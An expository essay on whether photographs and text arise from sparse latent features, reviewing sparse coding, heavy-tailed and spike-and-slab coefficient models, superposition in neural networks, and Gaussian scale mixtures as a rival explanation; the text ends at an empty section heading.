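# Is natural data generated by sparse latent features?

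## What does it mean to say that data come from sparse latent features?

A latent feature is a hidden variable that helps determine what people observe, such as "there is an edge here" for a photograph or "the text is about music" for a text. A generative model is a probabilistic procedure that first samples these hidden variables and then samples the observed data based on their values. Many theories of perception, and many theories of how artificial neural networks store information, assume that there are very many possible features but that any one image or text contains only a few of them. Data of that kind come from *sparse* latent features.

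*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the idea with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The headline discusses tennis, mentions Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal, and describes a championship match that takes place in England and ends in a decisive victory. A reader could list a few more features, but nearly everything else a text can be about, such as cats or algebraic geometry, is absent.

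A photograph of a dog asleep on a lawn works the same way, at several levels. It contains a dog and grass. It also contains a dark edge along the dog's back, at one place and one angle, but lacks most of the edges that a camera could have recorded at other places and angles. Neither the headline nor the photograph comes with a list of its features, so somebody has to propose them, and a different proposal may make the same data look more or less sparse.

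### The model and its four conditions

The sparse-feature model is usually a sum:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i \varphi_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{with most } a_i \text{ exactly zero.}$$

Here $x$ is one sample, written as a list of numbers. For a patch of a photograph 12 pixels wide and 12 pixels high, the list has 144 brightness values, one per pixel. Each $\varphi_i$ is the pattern that feature $i$ adds to the patch, such as a short bright bar at one position and angle, and it also has 144 entries. The coefficient $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this patch, and it is zero when the feature is absent. $M$ is the total number of available features, which may be far larger than 144. Finally, $\varepsilon$ is noise, the small part of $x$ not accounted for by the features.

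*Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) used this equation for photographs of natural scenes. *Learning Sparse Multiscale Image Representations* (Sallee and Olshausen, 2002) gave each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero and otherwise drew it from a Gaussian (a bell curve).

The model combines four conditions. Its features are *rare*, meaning each is absent from most samples. They come *few at once*, so each sample contains only a small share of all the features. They are *independent*, meaning the presence of one gives no information about the presence of the others. They are *additive*, meaning their contributions sum and no feature changes another's contribution. Lewicki and Olshausen adopted all four for photographs, but data can satisfy some and violate others.

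Some arithmetic helps with the first two. Suppose that a photograph can contain any of 10,000 independent features, each present with probability 0.002. The number present has mean 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 and variance 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998 = 19.96, so its standard deviation is about 4.5. Roughly 97 photographs in a hundred would contain between 11 and 29 features. (That is already a strong prediction. A blank wall and a street market would have to contain similar numbers of features, nearly every time.)

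If there are a million independent features, each present with probability 0.001, then each feature is rarer than in the previous case, but a typical sample contains about 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 32. That is few compared with the total number of features: 0.1%, half the share in the previous case. But it is many if the sample is a patch of 144 pixels, because there are then about seven unknown strengths for every number observed, and nobody could determine the features from the patch alone. So the count matters as well as the share, and making each feature rare does not by itself limit the count.

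With stronger dependence, each feature can be rare even though some samples contain many features. If the same 10,000 features, each with probability 0.002, always occur together, then 499 samples in 500 are empty and the remaining one contains all 10,000. Each feature is as rare as before and the average is still 20 features per sample, but no sample contains 20. Conversely, a text can contain few features even if one of them is common, such as "written in English" in an English newspaper. Rolls and Treves (1990) drew the corresponding distinction for neurons. In a sparse representation, a given stimulus activates only a small fraction of the neurons, whereas a finely tuned neuron responds to only a small proportion of the stimuli.

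Independence also fails in a much milder way in real text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) recorded which frequent words appeared in each of about 1.8 million lines or paragraphs of text. A single line contains few words of the vocabulary, so most words are rare across lines, but the words showed richer patterns of correlation than the artificial data of earlier work. In the extreme case, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a method that learns only by reconstructing the data cannot separate two features that always occur together, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

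Additivity is a different sort of condition because it concerns how features combine when they are present. When a dog stands in front of a fence, the dog's brightness replaces the brightness of the boards behind it rather than adding to it. This is true even if dogs and fences are rare and occur independently.

### Exact zeros and small values

A set of coefficients is sparse if most of them are exactly zero. It is compressible if the few largest coefficients approximate the sample well, even if the others are small but not zero. A single coefficient is heavy-tailed if, across many samples, it is very close to zero or very far from zero more often than a Gaussian variable with the same variance.

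Specialists often treat being rarely nonzero and having a heavy-tailed distribution as the same property. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* describes coefficients that are rarely nonzero, or "in other words", have a distribution with a peak at zero and heavy tails. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, equated sparseness with high kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails. The kurtosis of a variable with mean zero is its average fourth power divided by the square of its variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian.

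The Laplace distribution, which Lewicki and Olshausen chose for their coefficients, shows why the difference matters. It has a sharp peak at zero and a kurtosis of 6, so it is heavy-tailed. But the probability of drawing exactly zero from it is zero, so it is not sparse. It isn't very compressible either. In a long list of independent Laplace coefficients, the largest tenth by magnitude account for about 60% of the sum of squares, compared with 44% for Gaussian coefficients. By comparison, a coefficient that is zero 998 times in a thousand and otherwise Gaussian has a kurtosis of 1,500. A sparse-feature model would therefore lead us to expect high kurtosis in photographs, but models whose coefficients are never exactly zero can produce it too.

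### Sparse data and sparse codes

The word "sparse" has a second ambiguity. In the university lecture *Sparse coding*, Braun (2020) distinguishes between a statistical property of natural images and sounds, a hypothesis about neurons in sensory cortex, and a practical method of learning. Only the statistical property concerns the data. The learning method produces a sparse description of almost anything, because its designers build the sparsity in.

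Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, used a penalty to favour sparsity. Their procedure, whose results on photographs made the approach famous, searches for patterns and coefficients that minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the squared error between the image and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, such as the sum of their absolute values, whose weight the researchers choose.

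Lewicki and Olshausen interpret the penalty as a probability distribution that the modeller assumes before seeing any image. With the Laplace distribution, their search for the most probable coefficients sets many of them to exactly zero, even though the distribution almost never produces a zero. Those zeros come from choosing the single most probable answer, so they don't show that anything was absent from the scene.

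The same caution applies to the sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations (its internal numbers) from only a few active units. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) lists the usual ways to enforce this, such as capping the number of active units at $k$. A sparse autoencoder trained on pure static with a cap of 32 will describe every sample with at most 32 units. The cap guarantees this whatever the data, so evidence about the data has to come from something else, such as the size of the reconstruction error and how it compares with a rival model's error.

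### From vision science to neural networks

The idea of sparse features began as a proposal about brains. The physiologist Horace Barlow, quoted in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987), suggested that vision represents scenes "by activity of a sparse selection of reliable and nonredundant (i.e., independent) elements". This phrase contains two of the four conditions, that few elements are active at once and that they are independent, but Barlow proposed them as aims for a code.

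Field passed photographs of six outdoor scenes from England and Greece through banks of filters that resembled cells in the visual cortex, and found that a small subset of the filters could carry most of the information in each scene. The subset changed from image to image, which distinguishes sparse data from data that merely have few dimensions. In low-dimensional data, the same few patterns describe every image and the rest can be discarded, whereas sparse data require keeping all the patterns because each is needed for some images. Field himself said that six photographs could not prove anything. Olshausen and Field later made the claim explicitly about the data rather than the code, writing that natural images seem to have "sparse structure", by which they meant that a small number of descriptors, out of a much larger set, is enough to describe any given image.

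By 2012 the idea had become a general assumption about the world. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists several assumptions that might help a machine to learn, including sparsity, the assumption that only a small fraction of the possible factors are relevant to any given observation. The list is unranked, and it also includes the assumptions that concepts form hierarchies and that data lie near smooth low-dimensional surfaces.

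Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) rely much more heavily on sparsity in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an influential study of how networks store features. They argue in a few lines that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog head, and that most tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads) do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music. They cite the vision literature for support, then generate artificial data in which each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

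The examples are persuasive, but whether their features are sparse depends on what counts as one data point. Few positions in a photograph contain a horizontal edge, though most photographs contain one somewhere. If each position had an independent 1% chance of containing an edge, only about one in 23,000 photographs with 1,000 positions would have none. Similarly, a feature that is rare among tokens can appear in nearly every text.

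In superposition, a layer of a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap, and when one feature is present, those it overlaps with look slightly present too. These false signals are rare and small enough for a nonlinear step to filter out if few features are present at once. With many features present, the signals add up, and several different sets of features could explain the same activations.

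Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network with two dimensions and five features. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This is good evidence that sparse features make superposition worthwhile. But the researchers put the sparsity into the data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether photographs and texts have sparse features.

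*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives formulas for the number of dimensions that suffice when at most $k$ out of $m$ features are present. If the network may use any method to read the features back, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. If each feature must be readable by a single weighted sum, the number rises to about $k^2 \log m$. Ignoring constant factors, 20 features out of 10,000 need roughly 120 dimensions with any method and 3,700 with weighted sums. For 1,000 features out of a million, the figures are about 7,000 and 14 million. Since 14 million is more than the total number of features, a network limited to weighted sums would do better to give every feature its own dimension. Superposition with this simple readout therefore requires that only a small number of features be present at once, and that number can be large even if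 each feature is rare, when there are a million of them.

Current statements of the assumption differ on this point. Peng and colleagues assume that at most $K$ concepts describe any one input, though the total number of concepts may be enormous. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes features that are each nonzero with a small probability $p$, and calls this a common choice. Neither version is based on a count of features in real text. Garg and colleagues appeal to the intuition that a text expresses only a small fraction of possible concepts, and *From Approximation to Emergence* speaks of a "hope" that few features are active on each token.

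For text, the recent work also changes what the features add up to. A headline is a string of words, so features such as "tennis" and "England" can't be added together to produce one. In the equation that Peng and colleagues use, the features add up to the vector of numbers that a language model uses to represent the headline. Garg and colleagues treat the features themselves as properties of the text alone, which could exist without any language model. On this reading, additivity is a claim about the network, and only rarity, fewness and independence are claims about the text.

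## What do edge-like filters reveal about photographs?

Much of the evidence for sparse features in photographs comes from filters, which are small grids of weights. To apply a filter, a computer lays the grid over part of a photograph, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight covering it, and adds up the products. The total is the filter's response at that place.

A simple edge-like filter is one pixel high and six wide, with weights −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1. On an even stretch of sky, where all six pixels have brightness 100, its response is 0. On a wall that gets gradually lighter, from 100 to 105, the response is 9. Across the outline of a roof, where the brightness jumps from 50 to 200, the response is 450. Smooth surfaces fill most of a typical photograph, so most responses are close to zero, and the few outlines produce very large ones. A histogram of the responses therefore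 has a tall, narrow peak at zero and much longer tails than a Gaussian.

### The shape of the histogram

Simoncelli (1999), in *Higher-order Statistical Models of Visual Images*, measured this shape with wavelets, a family of filters that share one basic form but differ in size, orientation and position. The wavelets in this study were mutually perpendicular, so each response was also the coefficient that its pattern needs when a computer rebuilds the photograph as a weighted sum. Simoncelli pooled the coefficients of all wavelets with the same size and orientation and fitted them with a generalized Laplacian density:

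$$P(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-|c/s|^{p}}, \qquad Z = \frac{2s}{p}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{1}{p}\right).$$

Here $c$ is the coefficient, $s$ sets the width of the distribution, $p$ sets its shape, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The density is Gaussian when $p = 2$ and Laplace when $p = 1$. Smaller values of $p$ make the peak sharper and the tails heavier. For photographs, $p$ typically fell between 0.5 and 0.8, which corresponds to a kurtosis from about 25 down to 9.

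Simoncelli measured the fit by how many more bits it would take to encode a coefficient using each model than using the actual histogram. Across 13 images and nine combinations of size and orientation, the generalized Laplacian came within 0.25 bits per coefficient. A Gaussian with the right variance was often off by more than one bit, so the probability it gave the observed values was, on a geometric average, less than half of what the histogram gave them. The result depended little on the choice of wavelet, as long as the filters were selective for orientation and covered about one octave (a doubling) of spatial frequency.

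So photographs are not Gaussian. But like the Laplace distribution, the density that fits them so well never produces a coefficient of exactly zero. The histogram has no gap between "no edge here" and "a faint edge here", as the gradually lighter wall suggests. A sparse-feature model with a little noise could produce a histogram like this. So could a model in which every coefficient is always present and neighbouring coefficients share a contrast that varies from place to place. The next section covers this second model.

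### Learning the patterns from photographs

Simoncelli chose the filters in advance. Olshausen and Field instead let a computer find the patterns, which gives the photographs more of a say in the result. Their method, sparse coding, learns a dictionary: a set of patterns, or atoms, from which the computer rebuilds every patch as a weighted sum. Writing $I(x,y)$ for the brightness of the patch at position $(x,y)$, $\varphi_i$ for atom $i$ and $a_i$ for its coefficient, the method tries to make this cost small:

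$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i \varphi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

These are the squared error and the sparsity penalty from the previous section. Here $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of coefficient $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. For the function $S$, Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$, and got qualitatively similar results with all three.

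Each of these functions penalises a few large coefficients less than many middling ones with the same sum of squares. With $\log(1+x^2)$, for example, two coefficients of 1 give a total penalty of $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, while a single coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$ gives $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

The computer starts with random atoms and alternates between two steps. In the inference step it keeps the atoms fixed and looks for the best coefficients for one patch, by repeatedly changing each $a_i$ in proportion to

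$$b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\, a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_i} S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

The quantity $b_i$ is the ordinary filter response, with the atom as the filter. $C_{ij}$ measures how much atoms $i$ and $j$ overlap, so the second term subtracts whatever the atoms already in use account for. If two similar atoms both match an edge, the one that matches better gets a large coefficient and the other gets a small one. The last term pulls the coefficient towards zero.

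In the dictionary step, the computer compares each patch with its reconstruction and moves every atom slightly towards the part of the patch that is still missing, in proportion to the atom's coefficient:

$$\Delta \varphi_i = \eta\, \big\langle (I - \hat{I})\, a_i \big\rangle.$$

Here $\hat{I}$ is the reconstruction, $\eta$ is a small step size and the brackets denote an average over many patches. A patch contributes nothing to the update of an atom that was inactive in it. The procedure also adjusts the length of each atom so that all coefficients have the same variance. Without this correction, the atoms could grow and the coefficients shrink indefinitely, which would lower the penalty without making the coefficients sparser.

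Olshausen and Field ran this on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes and learned 144 atoms. Nearly all were oriented bars and edges that each occupied a small part of the patch and covered a limited band of spatial frequencies. A few atoms spread more widely and represented coarse variation. The objective has no term for edges, position or orientation.

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, the better-known paper that Olshausen and Field published in the same year, includes a good control for whether the procedure would produce such atoms from any data. They made artificial images from a few randomly chosen single pixels, a few gratings that each filled the whole image, or a few overlapping edge-like patterns. In each case the method recovered the components they had used, so the edges in the main experiment come from the photographs.

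The sparsity of the coefficients is harder to attribute to the photographs. In that paper's main run, on 16-by-16 patches from ten scenes of the American northwest, the coefficients of the learned atoms had a kurtosis of 20. (The paper seems to use the convention in which a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 0, not 3.) But the coefficients of the random starting atoms already had a kurtosis of 7, because the penalty pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the atoms look like. Only the rise from 7 to 20 depends on having atoms suited to photographs.

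In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) showed that the activity in some sparse coding models becomes less sparse as they learn edge-like filters from natural images.

### Why principal components are not edges

Principal component analysis is the standard way to find important patterns in data. It picks the pattern along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular pattern along which they vary most after that, and so on. When Olshausen and Field applied it to 8-by-8-pixel patches from photographs, they got patterns that stretched across the whole patch and mostly did not look like edges.

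Principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels. If those correlations are the same everywhere in the scene, they determine only the strength of each spatial frequency. An edge also depends on how the waves at those frequencies line up. Adding waves of many frequencies can produce a sharp step in brightness, provided they all cross zero at the same point. Shifting each wave by a random amount leaves its strength unchanged but turns the step into a cloudy pattern. Principal component analysis can't distinguish the two images. Olshausen and Field got identical-looking components from natural scenes and from random noise with the same strength at each frequency.

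They also made the point with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels within a radius of 8 pixels, then generated a new image with the same statistics. The new image had no lines. When they instead matched the joint statistics of whole blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, the new image had lines again, even though the blocks covered a much smaller area.

The learned edges are thus a sign that photographs have structure beyond pairwise correlations. No Gaussian model can capture this structure, because pairwise correlations fully determine a Gaussian with mean zero. Sparse features could be one source of it.

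### How sparse is the best-fitting model?

Olshausen and Field set the weight of the penalty by hand, so their experiment could not measure how sparse photographs are. Berkes, Turner and Sahani tried to measure this in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models* (2007). They compared models with different degrees of sparsity and numbers of atoms to see which assigned the highest probability to real patches.

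Their coefficients followed a Student-t distribution, whose density is

$$P(c) \propto \left(1 + \frac{c^2}{\alpha s^2}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ gives a sharper peak and heavier tails. As $\alpha$ grows, the distribution approaches a Gaussian. When $\alpha \leq 2$, the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite.

The score was the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the patches under a model, averaged over every dictionary and set of coefficients the model allows rather than computed only at the best ones. This score penalizes complexity because a model with unnecessary atoms spreads its probability over many data sets that never occur, leaving less for those that do.

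Nobody can compute this average exactly, so Berkes and colleagues used two approximations. The faster one estimated the number of atoms by starting with more than necessary and shrinking the superfluous ones to nothing. But it approximates the distribution of plausible coefficients by one with a single peak, which works well for nearly Gaussian models and badly for sparse ones, so it is biased towards models that are not sparse. To compare degrees of sparsity, they used a slower method based on random sampling. On artificial data with a known answer, the sampling method gave values of $\alpha$ close to the true one. The fast method recovered the right number of atoms for data with up to twice as many atoms as dimensions.

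The real data were 9-by-9 patches from 36 photographs of nature. The researchers reduced each patch from 81 numbers to 36 and tried 20 values of $\alpha$. The marginal likelihood rose steadily as the models became sparser and was highest at the sparsest setting, $\alpha = 2.09$. The biased fast score fell as sparsity increased over most of the range, so the conclusion depends entirely on the sampling estimate.

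Berkes and colleagues found that the best dictionary had 1 to 1.3 times as many atoms as the data had dimensions, or roughly 36 to 47 atoms for 36 dimensions. This is surprisingly few, since one would expect a dictionary many times larger than the number of dimensions if photographs consist of a few elements from an enormous stock. Sparser models tended to have larger dictionaries, as one would expect, but the relationship was weak.

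These results support heavy-tailed coefficients more than they support rare features. Berkes and colleagues tested a single family of distributions, none of which produces exact zeros. The heaviest tails they tested fit the data best, and even heavier ones may fit better. The researchers had doubts about the family, since at low $\alpha$ it allows extremely large coefficients that real patches may never contain. They also called independence and linear addition "drastic approximations".

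### Models with exact zeros

A spike-and-slab distribution does allow a feature to be absent. The spike is a probability $1 - \pi$ that the coefficient is exactly zero. With the remaining probability $\pi$, the coefficient comes from a continuous distribution, the slab. (The model of Sallee and Olshausen, which appeared in the previous section, has this form, with a Gaussian slab.)

Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, give a further reason to prefer a spike-and-slab distribution to a Laplace distribution. A Laplace distribution has one parameter, which controls both how often a coefficient is near zero and how large it is otherwise. A spike-and-slab distribution controls these separately, and there is little reason to think that how rare a feature is determines how strong it is. In one of their trained models, with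 6,000 features and patches of 6 by 6 pixels, the estimated probability that a feature was present fell below 1% in 99.7% of cases, which leaves about 18 candidate features per patch. They add that assuming independent features probably makes this a poor model for generating images, though they needed it only for recognising objects.

The usual shortcut for fitting such a model, taking the single most probable set of coefficients, fails because the spike has infinite density at zero, so the most probable answer is always that every coefficient is zero. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (Fang, Mudigonda and colleagues, 2022) samples the coefficients instead. Its algorithm moves the coefficients toward more probable values while adding random noise, so that over time it visits each possible explanation of a patch in proportion to its probability. It can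 then estimate $\pi$ from the data, without a penalty set by hand.

They applied it to patches of 8 by 8 pixels with dictionaries of different sizes. The estimated $\pi$ fell in inverse proportion to dictionary size, so the average number of active atoms stayed nearly constant. This is odd if the extra atoms are real features, because a larger dictionary could contain more specialised atoms, such as a particular corner in place of two separate edges, and fewer of them should then be enough for each patch. Earlier work had found that the number of active atoms decreased, but it used the single most probable answer.

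An experiment by the same group on artificial images made of horizontal and vertical bars suggests an explanation. When they fitted the images with twice as many atoms as there were bars, the algorithm learned every bar twice and gave each copy half the true probability. This splitting produces the same inverse proportion that they found in photographs. Fang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the assumption that atoms occur independently, because a model that cannot represent which atoms occur together may benefit little from a large dictionary.

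The share of active atoms is therefore a poor measure of sparsity, because doubling the dictionary can halve it. The number of active atoms is more informative, and here it did not fall.

The assumption that components add together also matters. *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding* (Shelton, Sheikh and colleagues, 2015) combined a spike-and-slab prior with a rule that gives each pixel the value of the brightest overlapping component instead of their sum. On images full of objects that cover one another, this model found a small set of edge-like components, but the additive model did not find them at any level of sparsity.

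### Heavy tails without sparsity

How far is a heavy-tailed distribution from a sparse one? Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, offer a precise way to answer. Take a very long list of independent coefficients, keep the largest ones, set the others to zero, and see how much of the energy (the sum of squares) disappears. If one keeps a fraction $\kappa$ of the list, the lost share of the energy approaches

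$$G(\kappa) = \frac{\int_0^{t} x^2\, \bar{p}(x)\, dx}{\int_0^\infty x^2\, \bar{p}(x)\, dx},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the density of the coefficients' absolute values and $t$ is the threshold that a fraction $\kappa$ of them exceed.

For the Laplace distribution with scale 1, the absolute values have density $e^{-x}$. The fraction above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, so $t = \ln(1/\kappa)$. Integrating by parts gives $\int_0^t x^2 e^{-x}dx = 2 - (2 + 2t + t^2)e^{-t}$, and the integral over all values is 2. Dividing one by the other and putting $\kappa$ for $e^{-t}$ yields

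$$G(\kappa) = 1 - \kappa\left(1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{\kappa} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^2\right).$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, the logarithm is 2.303 and the bracket is $1 + 2.303 + 2.651 = 5.954$. The lost share is then $1 - 0.595$, or about 40%, which leaves the 60% quoted in the previous section. The same calculation gives the following figures for other distributions.

| Distribution of the coefficients | Kurtosis | Energy lost when keeping the largest 10% | Probability of exactly zero |
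|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 56% | 0 |
| Laplace | 6 | 40% | 0 |
| Generalized Laplacian, $p = 0.8$ | 8.6 | 34% | 0 |
| Generalized Laplacian, $p = 0.5$ | 25 | 20% | 0 |
| Student-t, $\alpha = 2.09$ | infinite | 5% | 0 |
| Zero nine times in ten, otherwise Gaussian | 30 | 0% | 90% |

The two generalized Laplacians mark the ends of the range that Simoncelli measured. Coefficients in this range are more compressible than Laplace ones, but discarding nine tenths of them would still lose between a fifth and a third of the energy. A truly sparse list with about the same kurtosis as the $p = 0.5$ case loses nothing, so kurtosis is a bad guide to compressibility. The Student-t distribution that did best for Berkes and colleagues loses almost nothing in the limit of an endless list (realistic lists lose more), even though all its coefficients are nonzero.

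Gribonval and colleagues also studied how well a long list of coefficients can be recovered from a smaller number of random weighted sums. Methods that look for sparse solutions do this well when the list is sparse. But when the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution and the number of sums is less than about 15% of the length of the list, ordinary least squares, which makes no use of sparsity, beats even an idealised sparse method that knows in advance which coefficients are largest. So Laplace-distributed coefficients can't explain why sparse methods succeed on photographs. That success requires much more compressible data.

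### How compressible are photographs?

To test whether photographs are that compressible, the same researchers took 100 random patches from the Berkeley database of photographs at each of several sizes, from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256 pixels. They computed wavelet coefficients for each patch, sorted them by magnitude, and compared the averages with the predictions of various distributions.

A generalized Laplacian with $p = 0.7$, in the middle of Simoncelli's range, fitted the smallest patches well. In larger patches it still matched the many small coefficients, but not the few large ones, which carry most of the energy. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted better because it has heavier tails, which fall off only as a power of the coefficient's size. For a second set of coefficients, from the discrete cosine transform (which splits each patch into waves), a Student-t equivalent to $\alpha \approx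 1.64$ also fitted well. Both of these heavy-tailed fits have infinite variance, and a theorem in the paper then implies that photographs become compressible to any desired accuracy as their resolution increases.

This is a claim about a limit, based on curves that the researchers tuned by hand and on a theorem that assumes independent coefficients, though they say wavelet coefficients are not independent. A more basic problem is that they pooled coarse and fine wavelets, and coarse coefficients are much larger in photographs. Suppose an image of 256 by 256 pixels were pure Gaussian noise, with no edges, but had equal energy in each of its eight octaves of spatial frequency, as photographs roughly do. The coarsest six octaves would contain only about 6% of the coefficients but 75% of the energy. Keeping the largest 10% of the coefficients would therefore lose less than 25% of the energy,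 a better result than for Laplace coefficients. Part of the compressibility of photographs must come from this difference in size between coarse and fine coefficients. That part has nothing to do with rare features, because the coarse coefficients are large in almost every photograph.

Whitening removes this effect by rescaling the frequencies so that all have about the same strength. Perrinet (2016), in *Biologically-inspired characterization of sparseness in natural images*, whitened 600 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and rebuilt them from edges. The dictionary contained edges at 24 orientations and 8 sizes in every position, which gave about 16.7 million coefficients. The algorithm found the edge that best matched the image, subtracted part of it, and repeated this on what was left. On average, 2,048 edges accounted for more than 95% of the energy.

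The 2,048 edges amount to one for every 32 pixels, which is strong evidence that a small number of edges describes a photograph well. They are also only about one in 8,000 of the edges in the dictionary, but that figure mostly reflects the dictionary's size. However, the strengths of the edges showed no sign of a boundary between present and absent features. In each photograph they followed a smooth log-normal distribution (their logarithms were Gaussian), so the number 2,048 depends on where Perrinet chose to stop.

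The photographs also differed widely, from a few isolated contours to dense texture all over. If the edges were rare and independent features, the previous section's arithmetic implies that a count averaging about 2,000 per photograph would typically vary by only about 45. Either the edges depend on each other, or they all depend on something else that changes between photographs, such as the overall contrast.

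## Can shared contrast and occlusion explain the same image statistics?

Varying contrast might explain the heavy tails as well as the uneven edge counts in Perrinet's photographs, as Roland Baddeley argued in 1996. Baddeley studied filters whose weights add up to zero, like the six-pixel edge filter in the previous section. Local contrast varies across a photograph, and this variation alone predicted the distribution of the filters' responses well, including the kurtosis. Of the filters Baddeley tested, the one whose responses had the highest kurtosis simply subtracted one pixel from its neighbour. Heavy-tailed responses are therefore weak evidence that a filter detects a feature.

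In a picture made entirely of static, with no edges or objects, the static could be faint over nine tenths of the area and about 9.5 times stronger in the remaining tenth. Filter responses would be Gaussian within each region, but a histogram of the responses across the whole picture would have a tall peak from the faint region and long tails from the strong one.

### Gaussian scale mixtures

Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, described photographs with a model of this kind, the Gaussian scale mixture:

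$$x = \sqrt{z}\,u.$$

Here $x$ is a list of wavelet coefficients from one neighbourhood of the photograph, $u$ is a list of Gaussian variables with mean zero, and $z$ is a positive random number that multiplies the whole list. A large $z$ means that this part of the photograph has high contrast. If $\varphi(z)$ is the density of $z$ and $C$ is the covariance matrix of $u$, the density of $x$ is an average of Gaussians with different widths:

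$$p(x) = \int \varphi(z)\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, 0,\, zC)\, dz.$$

Suppose each entry of $u$ has variance 1. Then a single coefficient has mean square $E[z]$ and mean fourth power $3E[z^2]$, so its kurtosis is

$$\frac{3\,E[z^2]}{E[z]^2}.$$

$E[z^2]$ is larger than $E[z]^2$ whenever $z$ varies, so any variation in contrast pushes the kurtosis above 3, which is Baddeley's objection.

For the picture of static, let $z$ be 9.1 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 otherwise. Then $E[z] = 0.91 + 0.09 = 1$ and $E[z^2] = 8.281 + 0.009 = 8.29$, so the kurtosis is about 24.9. This is close to 25, the top of the range that Simoncelli measured in photographs.

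The same histogram would also arise if each coefficient had its own $z$, drawn independently of its neighbours'. This is close to the sparse-feature model, since each pattern is strong one time in ten and faint otherwise, regardless of the others. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at several coefficients together. For two coefficients $x_1$ and $x_2$ whose Gaussian parts are independent, the mean of $x_1^2 x_2^2$ is $E[z^2] = 8.29$ if they share $z$, and $E[z] \times E[z] = 1$ if each has its own.

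| | Coefficients share one $z$ | Each coefficient has its own $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of one coefficient | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Mean of $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of $x_1^2 x_2^2$ | 8.29 | 1 |
| Chance that $x_2$ is beyond ±2, if $x_1$ is | 51% | 5% |
| Kurtosis of the sum of 100 coefficients | 24.9 | 3.2 |

The sum of many independent coefficients is nearly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. If the coefficients share $z$, their sum is $\sqrt{z}$ times a Gaussian, so its tails are as heavy as those of a single coefficient.

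### What neighbouring coefficients do

Neighbouring wavelet coefficients in real images follow the pattern expected from shared contrast. *Modeling the Joint Statistics of Images in the Wavelet Domain* (Simoncelli, 1999) compared pairs of wavelets that were close to each other in position, orientation or size. Their coefficients were nearly uncorrelated, and knowing one was almost no help in predicting the other's sign, though it helped a lot in predicting the other's magnitude. Given one coefficient $p$, the variance of its neighbour $c$ was roughly proportional to $p^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is a constant. The variance was therefore nearly flat when $p$ was close to zero and grew roughly with the square of $p$ when $p$ was large.

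Plots of this relationship look like a bowtie. The relationship held across a wide range of images and weakened as the wavelets got further apart. So the multiplier is local, and modeling a photograph requires many of them. Simoncelli also fitted the histograms of a photograph of Einstein and generated a new image by drawing every coefficient independently. The new image had the right histograms but did not look much like a photograph.

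Wainwright and Simoncelli report that the Gaussian scale mixture accurately captures both the heavy tails and the dependence in variance. When they estimated the hidden multipliers from the photograph and divided them out, the resulting coefficients were close to Gaussian.

This result is hard to explain if a few strong features sit among many absent ones. If one coefficient in a neighbourhood of 100 is large and the other 99 are zero, dividing them all by their root mean square turns the large one into 10 and leaves the rest at zero, which is as far from Gaussian as before. Division makes the coefficients more Gaussian only if most of those in a neighbourhood are large or small together.

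Still, the features may be independent even though the wavelets are not, because wavelets may be the wrong dictionary for them. A single edge can excite several wavelets at the same place, since no wavelet matches it exactly. Simoncelli showed this with 400 artificial images, each containing one disk of random size, position and brightness plus a little noise. Their coarse and fine wavelets were related in much the same way as those of photographs.

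### How much do edge-like filters gain?

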